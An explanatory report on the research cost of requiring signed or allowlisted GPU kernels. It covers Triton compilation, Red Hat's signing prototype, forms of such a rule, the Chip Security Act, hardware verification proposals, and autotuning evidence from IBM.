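# What requiring signed or allowlisted GPU kernels would cost AI research

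## GPU kernels and what a signing rule would require

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that performs the same arithmetic on thousands of pieces of data at once. Most large AI systems are trained and run on GPUs or similar chips. A kernel, in this context, is a small compiled function that runs on a GPU, and is unrelated to the kernel of an operating system. One kernel might multiply two tables of numbers and another might add two lists. A program on the computer's ordinary processor launches them one after another.

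People who want to govern AI are interested in GPUs because they are physical objects that very few companies make. Most of their ideas concern where a chip is or how much computing it does. A kernel-signing rule would instead restrict the code, so that a chip would run a kernel only if an approved party had signed it or put it on a list. A regulator might use such a rule to block forbidden kinds of training, and a company might use it to block code that an intruder wrote to steal its models. The rule would be a problem for research because AI work constantly produces new kernels, often without the researcher noticing.

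### Two kernels: matrix multiplication and attention

Matrix multiplication takes up much of the computing in a neural network. Given tables of numbers $A$ and $B$, the kernel fills a table $C$ whose entries are

$$C_{ij} = \sum_k A_{ik} B_{kj}.$$

Multiplying two square tables with 4,096 rows each takes about 69 billion multiplications. No entry of the product $C$ depends on any other, so the kernel cuts $C$ into blocks and assigns each block to its own group of threads. The best block size depends on the chip's memory, the shape of the tables and the number format. Programmers usually fix such choices before compilation, and each combination of settings compiles to a separate version of the kernel, called a kernel variant.

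Attention is the operation by which a language model relates each token (a word or part of a word) to the others in a text. Each position $i$ has a query vector $q_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. The model scores every pair of positions, turns each row of scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j w_{ij} v_j,$$

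where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors.

The plain way to compute attention is to run separate kernels for the matrix multiplication that gives the scores, the division, the conversion to weights, and the second matrix multiplication. Between steps the GPU writes the intermediate table to its main memory and reads it back. For a text of 8,192 tokens the table has 67 million entries, or 134 megabytes in a 16-bit format, and a model has many such tables. A fused kernel avoids this data movement by doing several operations in one pass. A fused attention kernel goes through the keys block by block, so the full table never has to be in memory. For each query it keeps a running maximum of the scores, a running sum of the exponentials and a running output, and it rescales the sum and the output whenever a new block raises the maximum.

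### From source code to machine code

Researchers get their kernels from several tools. CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs, lets programmers write kernels in a dialect of C++. Triton is a language and compiler for writing fast kernels in a syntax close to Python. PyTorch, a widely used AI library, includes the function torch.compile, which takes a model's Python code, groups the operations into fused kernels where it can, and normally uses Triton to compile them.

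PyTorch comes with many kernels that its developers and Nvidia compiled in advance, including those for ordinary matrix multiplication. Even these may not be in their final form, because a CUDA program can contain both machine code for particular GPU generations and code in an intermediate language, which Nvidia's driver translates into machine code on the user's computer.

By contrast, a researcher who writes a fused attention kernel in Triton has only a Python text file at first. When the program first calls the function, Triton checks its on-disk cache of kernels from earlier runs for one that matches the function and its arguments. If it finds none, it compiles the source while the program is running, which is called just-in-time (JIT) compilation.

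The compilation stages save their output as files in a cache. *Protecting Triton kernel deployments with cryptographic signatures* (2026), from the software company Red Hat, describes the cached files for a simple kernel that adds two lists on an AMD GPU: two in Triton's own intermediate languages, one in the language of LLVM (an open-source compiler toolkit), one in AMD assembly code, and a binary for the driver to load. The next run finds these files and skips compilation. If the researcher changes the block size, the number format or a line of the source, no entry matches and Triton compiles another variant. With torch.compile, an edit to the model's code can be enough to generate new kernels, which the researcher may never see.

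### What a signature on a kernel proves

A cryptographic signature on a piece of code shows who approved it and that it has not changed since, but not what the code does. The signer uses a standard formula to compute a short fingerprint of the file, then combines the fingerprint with a private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. Changing a single bit of the file changes the fingerprint, so the check fails. Each variant of a kernel therefore needs its own signature, even when several come from the same line of source code.

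Red Hat built a working version of kernel signing for Triton, meant only to catch corrupted or tampered files. Without it, Triton loads any cached file that matches the function and its arguments, with no further checks. In Red Hat's procedure, the user first runs the program at small scale so that Triton compiles the kernels, then tests them, copies them to a separate directory and signs them there. A plug-in checks each signature before Triton loads the kernel. When the engineers overwrote part of one file with random data, the program stopped with an invalid-signature error.

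Triton's file layout prevented kernels from being signed during JIT compilation. Triton records each file's location in an index beside the kernel, and moving the kernel means rewriting the index, which breaks the signature. A compiler designed with signing in mind could presumably avoid this. A more basic limit is that the user controls the plug-in. Red Hat's sample configuration lets Triton compile and run any kernel missing from the signed directory. PyTorch and vLLM (a program for serving language models) also keep their own caches, which bypass the plug-in after the first load.

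A compulsory rule would need a check that the chip's owner cannot switch off, in the driver, the firmware or the chip itself. When a GPU with Secure Boot starts up, it checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware, the low-level code that operates the chip. Software, including the kernels that users load later, has no such protection, as Petrie and Aarne explain in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025).

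### Five forms of the rule

A rule that "only signed kernels may run" doesn't specify who holds the signing key or at what point a kernel must be signed, and both greatly affect a researcher's daily work.

| Form of the rule | Who acts | At what moment | What the researcher waits for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | An authority lists the only kernels a chip may run | Before use; the chip compares each kernel with the list as it loads | Nothing for a listed kernel; a new edition of the list for any other |
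| Per-binary approval | An outside authority approves each compiled kernel | After compilation, before the first run | A decision on every variant |
| Delegated signing | An approved organisation signs its own kernels with its own key | After compilation, before the first run | The organisation's internal signing step |
| Trusted-compiler signing | An approved compiler signs whatever it compiles | During compilation | Close to nothing, until the compiler itself changes |
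| Record-only rule | The chip or driver logs each kernel's fingerprint; inspectors check the log | At launch, with checks later | Nothing |

Signing latency is the time between having a compiled kernel and being allowed to run it. It could range from a fraction of a second to weeks, depending on the form of the rule and how the signer works.

Take a researcher who wants to know whether a language model learns better when attention fades with distance. She starts from an existing fused attention kernel in Triton and changes one line, so that the score becomes

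$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} - \lambda\,|i-j|,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how quickly attention fades. She passes $\lambda$ to the kernel as an ordinary argument, so trying another value needs no new compilation. She does want to compare three block sizes in two number formats, which makes six variants. Today she calls the function, waits for Triton to compile, and has her first result.

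Under an allowlist, the chip blocks all six kernels because they did not exist when the list was made. She can ask for them to be added to the next edition. Meanwhile, she can do the same arithmetic with listed kernels by subtracting the penalty between the ordinary scoring step and the ordinary conversion to weights. If a listed attention kernel accepts a table of corrections to the scores, she can supply the penalty that way. Both methods give the right answer, but each puts a table of 67 million entries back into memory. The allowlist therefore makes this experiment slower, increases its memory use, and rules out the longest texts. Other ideas would be harder to test, because no combination of listed kernels would run them at a usable speed.

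Under per-binary approval, the researcher can get the new kernel approved. She compiles the six variants, sends them to the authority, probably with the source code, and waits. If the first test turns up a bug, fixing it changes the machine code and the fingerprints of all six binaries, so their signatures no longer apply. The authority can learn little about the purpose of the surrounding program from even a careful reading of one binary, because the same matrix multiplication can train a model or serve it to customers.

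With delegated signing, she sends the variants to a server that her own laboratory runs. The laboratory decides whether the server signs automatically or a colleague reviews the variants first, so it controls how long she waits. The outside authority approves the laboratory beforehand and may audit it later. A student at a university without a key would have to find an organisation willing to sign for her, which would then be responsible for code it did not write.

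She would barely notice trusted-compiler signing at first, because an approved build of Triton would compile and sign the six variants in one step. The signing key would have to be kept out of her reach, in a protected part of the machine or on a remote compilation service, since otherwise she could sign anything. If she then found that Triton generated poor code for her new line and patched the compiler, the patched version would not be approved, and its kernels would have no valid signature. A kernel written by hand in assembly would not have one either. Trusted-compiler signing is also a weak restriction, because the signature only shows which compiler produced a kernel. Unless the compiler also screened the source, it would sign forbidden computations written in valid Triton code along with permitted ones.

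A record-only rule lets her run everything immediately and adds six fingerprints to a log. If an inspector asks months later what one of them stands for, she needs the source code and the exact compiler version, and recompiling has to reproduce the binary bit for bit. Her burden is record-keeping, but the regulator gives up any power to stop a kernel before it runs.

### Laws, bills and proposals in late 2026

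No law in force appears to require signed kernels, and a rule about individual kernels would go far beyond current regulation. Governments that regulate AI computing mostly regulate the total amount used. The EU's AI Act, for instance, imposes extra duties for general-purpose models whose training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the arrangements in the EU, the United States and the UK and found that all of them rely on figures reported by developers, with no independent technical means of checking them.

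The US Chip Security Act is the bill most often mentioned in connection with kernel signing, but revisions have moved it away from that idea. The US House of Representatives' original *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required location verification on exported AI chips. It also instructed the Commerce Department to examine "workload verification methods" and ways to modify the functionality of illicitly acquired chips. A study of workload verification could have led to rules about code. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered by Representative Huizenga of Michigan in June 2026, drops both of these instructions. It relies on site audits, attestations that all chips are accounted for, location checks by network signal, and other ways of showing that nobody has diverted a chip to a forbidden destination.

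The June text does not direct the Commerce Secretary to require anything that might hinder a chip's functionality, and it gives a kill switch as an example. It also does not extend the requirements to chips inside the United States, so it would not affect a researcher at an American university. However, the Secretary would have to review possible enhancements, including any method the Secretary thinks appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use" of the chips. Someone who wanted workload controls could try to get them through that review, though the limits on functionality would weigh against it. Supporters present the bill's narrowness as a merit. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, argues that software for location checks could not monitor workloads.

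The bill had not become law by early December 2026. A House committee approved a substitute text 42–0 in March, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act*. By July, press reports said the measure was headed for the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. The last lawmaker whose consent it needed agreed in December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but the defence package had not yet been released or voted on. She described the measure as one for location tracking or inventory monitoring. The two bills accompanying it restrict sales of chips and of chipmaking equipment.

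Proposals for international agreements come closer to a signing rule. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of such proposals, includes a category called "authorization", meaning advance approval of what a chip can run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses protected environments on existing Nvidia GPUs that could let one country test another's model, running only code both had approved, without either seeing the other's secrets. It also lists chips that work only with a valid signature for the workload, and lists of permitted or forbidden software, as possible mechanisms. But a workload is a whole job, such as a training run, and signing the job need not mean signing every kernel that a compiler generates during it.

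*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes both strict and lenient options. The strictest is "compliance-locked" chips, which would not run a forbidden workload. The most lenient is certificates that a chip issues to show which code and data produced a given model. This is similar to the record-only rule but applies to whole jobs. The paper suggests that Secure Boot might keep an operator from deleting certificates or failing to make them. It also warns that tamper-proofing, on which compliance-locked chips depend, faces major technical challenges. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a method that leaves the chip's software alone. The operator declares what a GPU is running, and a verifier measures the electric current it draws to look for departures from the declaration. Researchers could compile any code they liked, as long as the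 declaration stayed true.

Licences that the chip itself verifies are the best-developed mechanism related to kernel signing. In *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a chip that needs an active licence, uses it up as it computes, and slows down or turns off when the licence runs out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls this "offline licensing". Unlike a kernel signature, which authorises particular code to run any number of times, such a licence authorises an amount of computation by any kernels. An earlier CNAS report (2024) sketched a security module that would block a chip unless it had valid, up-to-date firmware and software and, where applicable, a current licence. If "software" included users' kernels, the module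 would enforce a signing rule.

Petrie and Aarne propose a more general mechanism, a separate processor beside the AI chip that checks the chip's work against rules that the parties to an agreement can update. A kernel allowlist could be one of those rules, though their detailed example counts arithmetic operations instead. They also want the system to leave development and debugging workflows largely undisturbed. Of the five forms above, per-binary approval would be the hardest to reconcile with that aim. None of this is close to deployment. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) listed both verifying workloads and enforcing restrictions on computing as unsolved problems, and Ansari still counts enforcement built into hardware among the least mature mechanisms.

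The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of security controls for AI developers who need to protect their models against the most capable state attackers, calls for signed kernels. It requires AI chips inside "weight enclaves", the protected zones that hold a model's learned parameters, to verify a cryptographic signature on all code before running it. This expressly includes the compiled binaries of individual operations. As one way to go further, the standard suggests restricting workloads to fused kernels that have been checked for any ability to leak data, alone or in combination.

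That is a strict rule, and inside the enclave it could amount to an allowlist. But it is a security standard, not a law, and the organisation that owns the model decides which certificates to accept, so it is a case of delegated signing. It is meant to stop theft and does not cover chips outside the enclave, where a developer could let researchers keep compiling freely. The standard includes no estimate of how much the control would burden people working inside.

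## Three views of the cost

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what a signing rule would cost AI research, or even a sustained argument about it. People have argued a good deal about related ideas, such as off-switches built into chips, processors that check a chip's work, and schemes for recording AI jobs and re-running some of them later. Those arguments suggest three views of kernel signing: that the cost would be prohibitive, that automatic approval could keep it small, and that a regulator should record kernels instead of blocking them. None of the arguments below was made about kernel signing, so each needs adjusting before it applies, and some become weaker as a result.

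### The cost would be prohibitive

The argument that comes closest to kernel signing began as a comment on a forum. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a way for rival states to check each other's AI data centres, partly by re-running a sample of past jobs and comparing the results with what the data centre originally sent out. Naci Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with risks from advanced AI. MIRI's page for the paper, dated June 2026, gives the intended readers as people working on verification between rival states, including for agreements to slow AI down. Cankaya asked for criticism, and one reader objected under the forum version of the paper that exact re-running was a much bigger demand than it looked. The reader's argument went roughly like this:

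1. Re-running a job bit for bit works only if every layer of the software gives identical results each time. The layers include the AI library, the mathematics libraries, the communication between chips, the data pipeline, every custom kernel, and the compiler's autotuning (compiling and timing many variants of a kernel and keeping the fastest).
2. One component that varies from run to run is enough to break the match. Some operations have no repeatable version, and developers cannot repair closed code that belongs to a vendor.
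3. Any software update can break the match without anyone noticing.
4. Developers would therefore have to "freeze the whole stack" or keep re-checking it forever, which would slow most real work, harmless work included.

The reader also predicted that if using monitored hardware means giving up the tools that make computing fast, serious work will move to hardware outside the scheme.

The choice of kernel can affect reproducibility because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ gives 0, while $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ gives 1. A GPU adds up a long list in pieces, and the kernel's block size helps determine which pieces it combines first. Two correct kernel variants can therefore produce sums that differ in the last digits. If autotuning picks a different variant next week, the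 team may not be able to reproduce this week's result exactly.

Cankaya replied that repeatable results are already normal when a model is answering requests, as long as the hardware and software stay fixed, and said that vLLM and two similar programs behave this way. The only real randomness Cankaya found came from race conditions, in which several threads update the same place in memory in whatever order they finish. Cankaya also thought that developers themselves want repeatable results because repeatability makes training more stable, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example.

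The reader conceded the point for answering requests but not for training. Each training step starts from the state that the previous step left behind, so to re-run one step, an inspector would need the training algorithm's working data and the model's parameters at that moment, which take up terabytes for the largest models. Cankaya had already suggested starting with answering requests and relying on audits of finished models until methods for training are ready. That would leave training unsolved for now, and researchers do much of their work there, since nobody can judge a new architecture or training method without training a model. Neither side measured how much slower a fully repeatable training run would be.

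Only part of this objection applies to kernel signing. A signature covers a kernel's machine code and not its output, so signed kernels could give slightly different answers every time, and the worry about repeatability doesn't apply. The worry about freezing still does, and it applies more to an allowlist than to Cankaya's system. Under Cankaya's system a developer can change a kernel today and may have to account for it later, whereas an allowlist stops the changed kernel from running at all. Per-binary approval comes close to the reader's other option, endless re-checking, because a Triton update that altered its generated machine code would invalidate the signatures on every affected kernel, even if no researcher had edited a line.

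Nvidia objects to outside control of its chips more because of security than speed. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a 2025 post by Reber on the company's blog, responds to proposals for controls that could disable GPUs remotely without the user's knowledge and consent. Reber argues that a secure system has several layers of protection, so that no single failure brings it down, and that a built-in off-switch breaks this principle because anyone who steals or abuses it can shut down the chips. He points out that GPUs also run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and supercomputers. He cites the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip that gave the US government access through a system of stored keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and Reber says that the mere existence of the government's access damaged users' trust. He concludes that chips should have no such controls.

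Reber does not mention kernel signing or the cost to research, but a signing authority could become the kind of single point of failure he describes. If its key leaked, attackers could approve their own kernels. If its service went down, nobody could run a new kernel until it came back. If it could withdraw approval from kernels already in use, it would in effect have an off-switch. An allowlist or per-binary approval run by one government body has all these problems. Delegated signing spreads the risk across many keys, although the authority could still withdraw a laboratory's permission to sign.

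The objection does not cover all signature checks. Nvidia uses them for firmware, and Reber accepts optional software features that the user controls. Nvidia also sells the chips, so it has a commercial reason to resist restrictions on them.

### Automatic approval could keep the cost small

The optimistic view draws on reports about flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), a scheme in which a separate "guarantee processor" checks an AI chip's work. Both sit inside a tamper-proof enclosure. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) makes the general case for the scheme, and Petrie and Aarne describe the engineering. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues had agreements between states in mind, and they say the whole proposal assumes AI could be as dangerous as nuclear technology. Their typical rules concern the total computing that goes into a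 model or the tests it must pass, not individual kernels.

By their reasoning, researchers should hardly notice a check on kernels if it is automatic and the set of operations is small. A processor beside the chip could check code on the spot, faster than a human reviewer and without sending the developer's secrets anywhere. AI work also consists mostly of a limited set of mathematical operations on large tables of numbers, so the checker would not need to understand every possible program.

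Nine of Petrie and Aarne's 25 design requirements are about limiting the burden on developers. These include leaving workflows largely undisturbed, keeping false alarms rare, and having little effect on the speed of connections between chips. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that extra cost would become significant at 1–2% in typical scenarios, 5% if developers need the system to satisfy regulations, and 20% if it has high-level backing.

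These figures describe how much overhead developers might tolerate, and the paper did not measure the overhead of a checking system. Some parts of the system could quickly use up that allowance. The paper estimates that encrypting all traffic between an Nvidia H100 chip and its main memory would take computing work equal to about 11% of the chip's capacity, while encrypting only the fast links between chips would take about 3%.

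The ceilings can still give a sense of how much lost kernel performance would be acceptable. Suppose that a share $f$ of a laboratory's GPU time goes to jobs that need a blocked kernel, and that each of those jobs takes $s$ times as long without it. The laboratory's total GPU time then rises by

$$f\,(s-1).$$

If the affected jobs take twice as long, the laboratory reaches the 5% ceiling when those jobs make up 5% of its GPU time. If they take three times as long, it reaches the ceiling at 2.5%. The formula leaves out people's time and any experiments that become impossible. A researcher who waits a day for approval of six variants has used almost no GPU time, so a rule could stay well within the 1–2% ceiling and still seriously harm her work.

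Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to automate the checks, and two of them are close to an allowlist. One is a library of approved operations. The developer declares each operation as the program runs, for example "multiply these two tables", and the guarantee processor confirms it. If the chip is trusted, the processor can read the kernel's instructions. Otherwise it recomputes a random part of the result and checks that it matches. They would like a guarantee processor powerful enough to double-check one of the 192 main computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, or about half a percent of the chip's computing power.

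A list of operations is much less restrictive than a list of binaries. The declaration describes what a kernel computes but not how, so a researcher could in principle write her own fast kernel for an approved operation. She could declare the fused attention kernel with the distance penalty as the series of ordinary operations it combines. To check one position in an 8,192-token text, the processor would compute that position's scores against all the keys, take one weighted average, and compare the result with the kernel's output, allowing for rounding. This takes about 1/8,192 of the kernel's work and does not require the full table of scores.

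This arrangement would keep much of the freedom that performance work depends on, but it checks results rather than signatures, and nobody has built it for real AI workloads. A programmer who wanted an operation outside the library would still have to wait for someone to add it.

The other option is to make the chip accessible only through an approved framework, perhaps a modified PyTorch. The framework would either lack the functions needed for forbidden work or have the checks built in. Petrie and Aarne concede that developers would then have to adapt their workflows to the framework, which is in tension with their goal of minimal impact.

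The constraints could rule out important work, for example if a framework required developers to declare a whole computation in advance. Petrie and Aarne note that this does not work for mixture-of-experts models, which choose a few of many sub-networks to process each token while the model is running. Many leading language models use this design, so such a rule would block mainstream research as well as exotic experiments. Petrie and Aarne prefer to log operations as they happen, partly because this gives developers more flexibility, but they say this approach needs significant research first.

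The reports also give reasons to doubt that approval could be fully automatic. Petrie and colleagues think checking every rule on the device is unlikely to be feasible, at least in early versions, because safety is hard to define precisely and a chip cannot detect a user's intentions. The device can distinguish permitted from forbidden work only if the computations differ. They add that updating the checks as AI methods change may be "expensive and slow", though they hope AI programming tools will reduce the cost.

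Automatic kernel approval is fastest when it checks very little, as with trusted-compiler signing, but a regulator who wanted to block forbidden training would need to check the whole job. The optimistic view depends on somebody making that check both fast and hard to fool.

### Recording would burden research less than blocking

Cankaya's system never decides in advance whether a job may run. It works in five steps:

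1. Devices on the data centre's network cables compute fingerprints of everything that passes in and out, and send only the fingerprints to the inspecting state.
2. The operator keeps the original data, or keeps the means to reproduce it.
3. The inspector later picks fingerprints at random and demands the data behind them.
4. Computers in a sealed room inside the data centre re-run the corresponding jobs and check whether they followed the rules.
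5. Only the verdict leaves the room, after both sides' machines agree on it.

Cankaya sums up the principle as "capture everything, challenge and audit random samples after".

One premise behind this view is that rival states will not trust each other's chips. Cankaya recommends that the field give very low priority to building AI chips that two rivals could both trust. Kernel signing would depend on such trust because the chip itself would enforce the rule. Another premise is that a cheater who wants to stay hidden has to avoid detection every time. Finally, an inspector can recheck old records with better software, whereas anyone deciding whether to sign a kernel has to rely on what they know that day.

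Cankaya's reasons are mostly about trust and detection, and the paper does not compare how recording and blocking affect researchers. Recording would still fairly clearly benefit them, because it removes signing latency and a mistaken suspicion leads to an investigation after the experiment instead of a refusal before it. One of the paper's example rules would still require approval of every AI model before deployment, but approving finished models happens far less often than compiling kernels, so it would interrupt research much less.

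Cankaya also says that a monitoring system will probably have to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, to be politically and commercially acceptable, although much higher costs would be sensible to avoid a catastrophe. Like the flexHEG figures, this is a judgement about what people would accept. It covers the price of the added equipment, not researchers' time or slower kernels, so it is not directly comparable with a 5% rise in the cost of running experiments.

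Random sampling is what might keep the checking cheap. If a fraction $p$ of the records break a rule and the inspector checks $n$ of them at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With 3,000 checks, the inspector has about a 95% chance of catching an operator who breaks the rules in 0.1% of cases. The number of checks needed does not grow with the size of the data centre.

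If a laboratory's log contains a million kernels and 1,000 of them are forbidden, checking 3,000 at random would probably find at least one. If only one kernel is forbidden, the same number of checks would find it about 0.3% of the time. An inspector would do better to sample by GPU time, since a forbidden training run that occupies a tenth of the chips would turn up in about a tenth of the samples, however few kernels it used.

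The forum version of the paper also estimates how many GPUs it would take to check answers with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving that a computation was correct without revealing its contents. If 100 GPUs, or 0.05% of a fleet of 200,000, made proofs, a day without failures would give 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of the fleet's answers to users broke the rules. The estimate is based on existing software and a fairly small model with 13 billion parameters. For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya expects to need ten times as many GPUs, or 0.5% of the fleet. Both figures are below the 1% target, but they apply only to answering users' requests, and the critics expect more difficulty with training.

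Recording still creates some work for researchers. To make exact re-runs possible, Cankaya would have operators record the hardware model, the exact parameters, how they split the work across chips, the software versions, any custom kernels, and the number of requests processed together. They would also have to avoid arithmetic with race conditions. A record-only rule for kernels could require less work, because recompiling would have to reproduce the binary but a new run would not have to reproduce the output.

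Log size could be a problem, though probably a manageable one. Petrie and Aarne assume that each chip runs 10 kernels a second and that describing each kernel takes a kilobyte, so 100,000 chips would add a gigabyte to the log every second. The assumed rate looks low. A 32-layer model running ten kernels per layer launches 320 kernels per pass, or 3,200 a second at ten passes a second. But a kernel's fingerprint usually takes only 32 bytes, and the log could store each distinct kernel once with a count of its launches.

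The critics were more worried about false alarms. Cankaya would use AI agents to judge whether some jobs broke the rules, and one commenter expected them to flag so many innocent jobs that a cheater could persuade inspectors to ignore the warnings. The reader who had objected to exact re-running agreed, and argued that no procedure for investigating warnings could fix a detector that is often wrong. Cankaya acknowledges that a mismatch could come from either cheating or a technical fault, and leaves largely open how to investigate it.

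False alarms would also fall unevenly on researchers, because an inspector, human or AI, will recognise standard code more easily than a new kind of kernel. Petrie and Aarne similarly argue that manual audits could take a lot of skilled engineers' time, especially when developers use substantially different architectures. The audits might also expose trade secrets, so Petrie and Aarne suggest giving regulators the logs only after a set delay, or leaving them on the machine unless an incident makes them necessary, like an aircraft's black box.

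Logging cannot block a kernel in advance, which matters more against some adversaries than others. Petrie and colleagues argue that automatic enforcement could matter against terrorists who do not fear punishment and states powerful enough to resist it. Cankaya instead assumes an adversary who wants to stay hidden. Logging is a poor substitute for blocking if a forbidden training run would do its damage before anyone read the log. Most research does not raise that concern, so a delayed check would be enough.

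### Four questions that divide them

Much of the disagreement comes down to facts about how AI researchers work and how a signing system would perform.

1. How many kernels do researchers and their tools compile, and when? If a project needs a few dozen, an outside authority might be able to review each one. If autotuning produces thousands in an afternoon, only automatic signing or a log could keep up.
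2. How long would each kernel wait? The optimistic view needs a wait too short to interrupt a researcher's train of thought, and a check that still tells the regulator something useful. A short wait also matters more if it comes in the middle of a running program than if it comes once, before a long training run.
3. How much research needs new kernels at all? Petrie and Aarne think that a limited set of operations covers most AI work, which would make an approved library tolerable. The forum critic thinks that fast computing depends on tools a controlled system would take away. Both could be right, if most researchers use standard kernels and a minority write the ones that everyone else later adopts.
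4. Can a rule spare small teams? Petrie and colleagues expect flexHEG to govern only the development that uses the most computing. A signing rule with the same limits might leave most university groups alone, unless they rent chips in the large data centres that the rule covers.

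## How many kernels autotuning and AI agents produce

The researcher with the distance penalty compiled six variants, one for each combination of the three block sizes and two number formats she picked by hand. Software that searches for fast kernels tries many more settings, and AI agents that write kernels also try many versions of the code. Most of these kernels run for a few seconds, turn out slower than another version and never run again, but a signing rule would have to cover all of them. IBM and Meta have both published searches that tried hundreds of candidates for a single kernel, though there is good evidence that finished software usually needs only a handful of variants.

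### How autotuning works

Autotuning replaces a programmer's guess about the best settings with a measurement. For the fused attention kernel with the distance penalty, a programmer might list these values:

| Setting | What it controls | Values to try |
|---|---|---|
| Query block | How many queries each group of threads handles together | 16, 32, 64, 128 |
| Key block | How many keys the kernel reads at each step | 16, 32, 64, 128 |
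| Warps | How many bundles of 32 threads work on a block | 2, 4, 8 |
| Stages | How far loading the next block overlaps with computing the current one | 1, 2, 3 |

The lists allow 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 144 combinations, and each one compiles to its own variant. With two number formats the researcher has 288 variants instead of six. If setting $j$ has $n_j$ possible values, the search for one format covers

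$$V = n_1 \times n_2 \times \dots \times n_m$$

variants, so a fifth setting with three values would triple the work.

Triton's built-in autotuner works through the list while the program is running:

1. The program calls the kernel with a table size that is new to the tuner.
2. The tuner compiles the kernel with the first combination of settings, launches it and times it.
3. It does the same for every other combination on the list, one after another.
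4. It uses the fastest variant for that call and for later calls of the same size.

Developers can also tune ahead of time by running the search once in a separate test program and releasing a kernel with the best settings built in. This compiles just as many variants, but they all stay on the developer's machine and users never wait for the search. Researchers can start a search without writing a kernel, because Inductor, the part of torch.compile that generates code, has an optional setting to time several implementations of an operation and pick one.

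With either kind of tuning, the tuner can time a variant only by running it, so a signing rule would require approval for the 143 variants it discards as well as the one it keeps. The number of signatures may still be lower than the number of trials, because programmers often pass a table's dimensions to the kernel as ordinary arguments, like $\lambda$ in the example, and one binary can then serve several sizes. Tuning for a second text length would partly mean timing binaries that are already signed. Most published figures count settings tried, not distinct binaries, so they may overstate how many signatures a search would need.

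### IBM's search for a fast attention kernel

In *GPU Performance Portability Needs Autotuning* (2025), Ringlein, Parnell and Stoica of IBM Research asked whether one Triton attention kernel could keep up with libraries that engineers had tuned by hand for particular chips. They compared their kernel, which had about 1,100 lines including the tuning code, with flash_attn, a library of nearly 70,000 lines optimised for Nvidia GPUs, and with AMD's version of it. They tested on an Nvidia A100 and an AMD MI250, using the dimensions of Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They varied the text lengths and batch sizes (the number of texts processed together) to match real requests.

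The tuner had up to 24 hours on each chip. Compilation took about 80% of the tuning time, so a full 24-hour search would include roughly 19 hours of compiling and five hours of running kernels.

For one case, a batch of 64 texts with a sequence length of 2,048 tokens, the tuner evaluated 450 configurations, 15 times as many as the 30 templates flash_attn had for the same chip and number format. The tuner's most diverse Triton variant used 475 different kinds of instruction, compared with 224 for the most diverse template, and some of the Triton binaries were more than ten times larger.

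Configuration 67 was the fastest. The researchers plotted the number and variety of instructions for all 450 configurations, and neither measure explained why. An authority reading the binaries probably could not have told which were fast either, so it could not have approved only a few promising ones. These 450 configurations also cover only one model, one batch size and one text length. According to Ringlein and colleagues, the search space for this kind of attention kernel has up to 1,000 configurations per tensor shape (the dimensions of the tables that go into the kernel), some of which do not work on certain GPUs.

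The tuned kernel ran at 0.78 to 2.3 times the speed of the hand-written libraries, with the same source code on both chips. A second test used RMS normalisation, a simpler kernel that rescales the numbers passing through a model. On the AMD chip it beat an automatically converted CUDA version by more than 20% on average. On the A100 it reached 91–98% of the CUDA version's speed in most cases, but only 60–90% for small workloads. That shortfall arose because the Triton compiler missed an optimisation for 16-bit numbers, and no choice of settings could have made up for it. A researcher might want to patch a compiler fault like this one, but trusted-compiler signing would keep her from doing so.

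Using the best settings for each case from one chip on the other cut speed by at least 20%, and sometimes by a factor of ten or more. The A100 ran at as little as 7% of its tuned speed with settings chosen for the MI250, and some settings did not work at all on the other chip. Allowlisted kernels could therefore be very slow on hardware they weren't tuned for. However, the A100 and MI250 come from different manufacturers and have quite different designs, so the loss between two generations of Nvidia GPU could be much smaller.

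These figures don't directly measure what a researcher would lose if she could not tune her kernels. The 2.3-fold gain is over a rival library, not over an untuned version of the same kernel. The gap between good and bad settings for complex kernels was nearly twentyfold, but an experienced programmer would presumably avoid the worst settings without a search.

### Most finished kernels need few variants

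Ringlein and colleagues also counted how many Triton kernels used autotuning in three open-source projects. They found 7 of 57 in vLLM, 9 of 61 in a collection of kernels from PyTorch's developers, and none of 13 in SGLang, another program for serving language models. Together that is 16 of 131, or about 12%. They gave three reasons for the low numbers:

- The built-in tuner slows down kernel launches and starts again whenever the program restarts.
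- Most people in the field want good benchmark results on the usual GPU and care less about other chips.
- The tuner needs a list of settings from the programmer, and a poor list gives poor results.

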